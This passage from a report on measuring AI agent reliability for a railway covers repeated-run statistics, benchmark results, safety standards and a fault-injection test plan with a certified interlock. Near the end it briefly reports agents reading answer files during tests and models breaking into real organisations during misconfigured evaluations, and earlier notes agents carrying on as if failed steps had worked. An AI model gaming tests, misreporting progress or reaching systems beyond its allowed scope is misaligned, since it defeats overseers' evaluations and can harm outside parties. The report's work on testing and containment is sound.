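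Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^*k*. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If it always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%, and the railway can give the tenth task to a person. The table shows published results, including some from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks. The last column shows what each result would have been if the model's chance of success were the same on every task.

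| Test | Model | One run | All *k* runs | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop tasks | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (*k* = 8) | 2% |
| FinancialAuditBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (*k* = 8) | 5% |
| FinancialAuditBench | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (*k* = 8) | 0.1% |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (*k* = 20) | 0.03% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (*k* = 20) | under 0.01% |

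The real results are far above those in the last column, so the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. But an agent can still be unpredictable on many tasks. On Thinkingbox, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4% of tasks, but succeeded in all 20 on only 10.9%. It therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 78.5% of tasks.

### A hundred steps in one run

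Errors can also build up within a single run. If a run has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed in 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that one unrepaired error makes the run fail.

If the agent notices and corrects half of its errors before they do harm, 61% of runs succeed, and this rises to 90% if it corrects nine in ten.

Errors may also occur together. Suppose a database restart causes ten wrong steps in one run out of ten, and the other nine runs have none. On average, 99% of steps are still right, but 90% of runs are free of errors. Dependence between steps can also make runs less reliable. Xing and Lin warn that a small misreading early in a task can cause further errors later. The railway therefore can't work out a run's reliability from the reliability of its steps and has to test whole runs.

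The evidence on how well agents recover from errors seems contradictory. On Thinkingbox, an average of 79.9% of each model's failures were cases where the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. Another 10.3% were wrong changes to the data. Yet when Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, most agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without the faults.

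The first of the two studies describes only failed runs, while the second compares each agent's success rate with faults to its own rate without them. An agent that fails most of its tasks can therefore still get a perfect score. One agent on Princeton's tracker scores 1.00 despite completing only 16.7% of its tasks. The faults in the two studies probably differed in difficulty too, because a retry often fixes a timeout, while an unmet condition may require a new plan.

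### Whether newer models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and turned off random token choice wherever the model allowed it, but the outcomes still varied. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning often hurt their performance more than a tool fault did. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on one of the two benchmarks it was no better than older models' at predicting which tasks they would fail.

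They found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, but the two still appear related. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate. Across all the agents on it, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 17% to 80%.

Five runs are too few to measure consistency well. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it would average 0.2, partly because five runs can't split evenly. Princeton University also corrected an earlier formula, which gave a score of 0 to any task whose five runs didn't all end the same way.

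The best evidence that newer models have improved is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. For each model, it considered only tasks the model had solved in at least two runs and measured how often the model solved them. Newer models solved them more often on five of six benchmarks, with medical questions as the exception. But a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and one correct answer was usually enough. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the model was also told after each submission whether its answer was right. The study therefore measures persistence as well as consistency, and the repair agent will not get that many attempts to close the right line.

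Later benchmarks give mixed results on consistency across repeated runs. On *APIFlow-Bench*, the strongest models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed in all five runs instead of one, while the small model GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3 points. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, the rate of solving a task in all five runs was about 31 points lower than the rate of solving it at least once. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, in one harness, had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times.

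Which model is most consistent can depend on the kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 was far more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on the auditing tasks. But in the programming tests of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine, although Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). A newer model can also do worse than an older one. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 65.4%. The railway therefore needs to test the agent on line closures rather than rely on a model's general reputation for reliability.

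In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect reliability to keep rising in a straight line, though they concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if it did. They think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before. For high-stakes work without supervision, they want success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating the higher rate would take 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

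Test results can also go out of date. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with 30 engineering problems that have no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The researchers can't tell whether the company had changed the model or whether its answers vary more than the first three runs showed. If the railway rents its model over the internet, it should repeat a fixed set of tests regularly and whenever the supplier announces a change.

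### What standards and law require

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, starts from a safety function, such as stopping a train at a red signal. Engineers assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. At the highest, SIL 4, the target rate of dangerous random hardware failures for a function in continuous use is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ an hour. A function needed only occasionally may fail between once in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵) and once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Rabanser and colleagues give 10⁻⁵, the strict end of this range, as the SIL 4 limit. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles, with a target rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour at its highest level.

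Neither standard sets a failure rate for software. They treat software faults as design mistakes and require a disciplined process of specification, review and testing to prevent them. A trained model does not quite fit this approach. When the crack detector misses a crack even though its chip is working properly, there may be no identifiable mistake to correct, but the railway can measure how often such misses occur.

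Both standards also call for engineers to list a system's functions and hazards, and usually to define a safe state, before they design the system. Engineers can do this for the crack detector, whose safe state is to stop. For an agent that chooses its own steps, any list of functions and hazards will be incomplete, and stopping is not always safe, as the stalled robotaxis showed.

Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for evidence about training data and inadequate outputs, but it still derives the model's requirements from a defined vehicle function. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI in safety functions generally, was still a draft in 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report that sorts AI technology into three classes. The first can meet existing safety standards, the second needs additional measures, and no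 sufficient measures are yet known for the third. An open-ended language model seems to belong in the third class, at least if it performs the safety function itself.

The EU AI Act applies to more than safety functions. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans but sets no failure rate or number of tests. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose, which is easier to define for a crack detector than for an agent that can use any tool on a network.

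These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's original text leaves railway equipment and cars mostly to their own laws, so Article 15 may affect the repair agent only indirectly.

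In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework treats reliability as a basic property of trustworthy AI. NIST has also drafted practices for benchmark evaluations. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University argued that today's benchmarks measure almost nothing but accuracy, and proposed its own reliability measures. In response to a separate request for information on AI agent security, it warned that agents behave inconsistently even when nobody attacks them. Anyone who relies on a benchmark assumes that its fixed list of tasks represents the job, though not that the system has a single fixed function. The railway would have to check against its own incident records that the tasks are representative.

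### A test plan for the railway

None of these documents covers how the railway should test all three systems together. A reasonable plan would be to inject the same four types of fault into each system and look for different consequences.

| Fault | Crack detector | Report writer | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Flip bits in weights and calculations, then compare the labels | Flip bits at the first token and at later ones, then check location and severity | Flip bits while the tools work normally, then compare the actions |
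| Power | Cut the power during a batch and look for missing scores | Cut the power during a report and look for a partial report that seems finished | Cut the power after the line closes but before the agent orders a crew |
| Service | Load an oversized settings file or an old model | Send requests to a wrongly configured server | Delete the agent's earlier reasoning while it waits for a crew |
| Tool | Supply a dark photograph or the previous night's | Supply an outdated repair procedure | Return a timeout, a wrong number of free crews or an empty list of orders |

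For the crack detector, the railway can compare each faulty run directly with a fault-free run on the same photograph. The results of the other two systems vary even without a fault, so the comparison needs many runs with and without the fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault lowers the repair agent's success rate from 90% to 85%, the railway would need about 680 independent runs with the fault and 680 without. At 20 minutes a run, that is about 450 hours in a simulator for one fault. A sensible plan would therefore concentrate testing on the moments when a fault could do the most harm, such as just after a line closes.

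The railway should also decide in advance which outcomes it will not accept even once. A late report might count as an ordinary failure, while reopening a line with a cracked rail would stop the trial. An obvious failure should count as less serious than one that is hard to notice.

After the simulator, the agent could work with real inspection data but without permission to change anything. Nowaczyk recommends introducing agents gradually in this way, starting with imitation tools, a simulator or read-only access. He also recommends limits on cost and on the number of actions, and a safe halt in which the agent stops acting, explains why and calls a person. These safeguards also need testing, because a spending limit that stops the agent between closing the line and ordering a crew could cause the same trouble as a power cut. Logs that engineers can replay would help them turn each failure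 into a new test.

The test environment can be faulty too. Each run needs its own copy of the railway's records, or one run's changes will affect the next. Princeton University found that agents in its tests could access the correct answers in a file on the test machine and on public websites, so it had to block access to both. Agents can also get out of a test. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The railway must therefore also verify that the simulator can't reach the real signals.

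Even a careful test plan can't show that the agent makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 100 million hours. But the railway could place a small conventional program between the agent and the signalling computer. This interlock's one fixed function would be to keep a line with an unrepaired crack closed unless an authorised person approves reopening it. Engineers could specify all its inputs and outputs and certify it under the existing standards. Stoica likewise proposes enforcing an agent's specification while the agent runs, as well as testing it beforehand.

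If the agent wrongly tries to reopen a cracked line in one run out of 1,000, and the interlock fails once in 10,000 demands, the line reopens once in ten million runs, provided the two failures are independent. They are not independent if both programs rely on the same maintenance database. When that database returns an empty list during a restart, the agent may treat the repair as finished, and the interlock may find no crack on record. The interlock therefore needs its own record of closed lines, and it must block reopening when data is missing.

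The interlock can stop a closed line from being reopened, but it can't detect when the agent has closed the wrong one. Until the railway has enough evidence about such mistakes, an engineer would have to compare each closure with the detector's original photograph.
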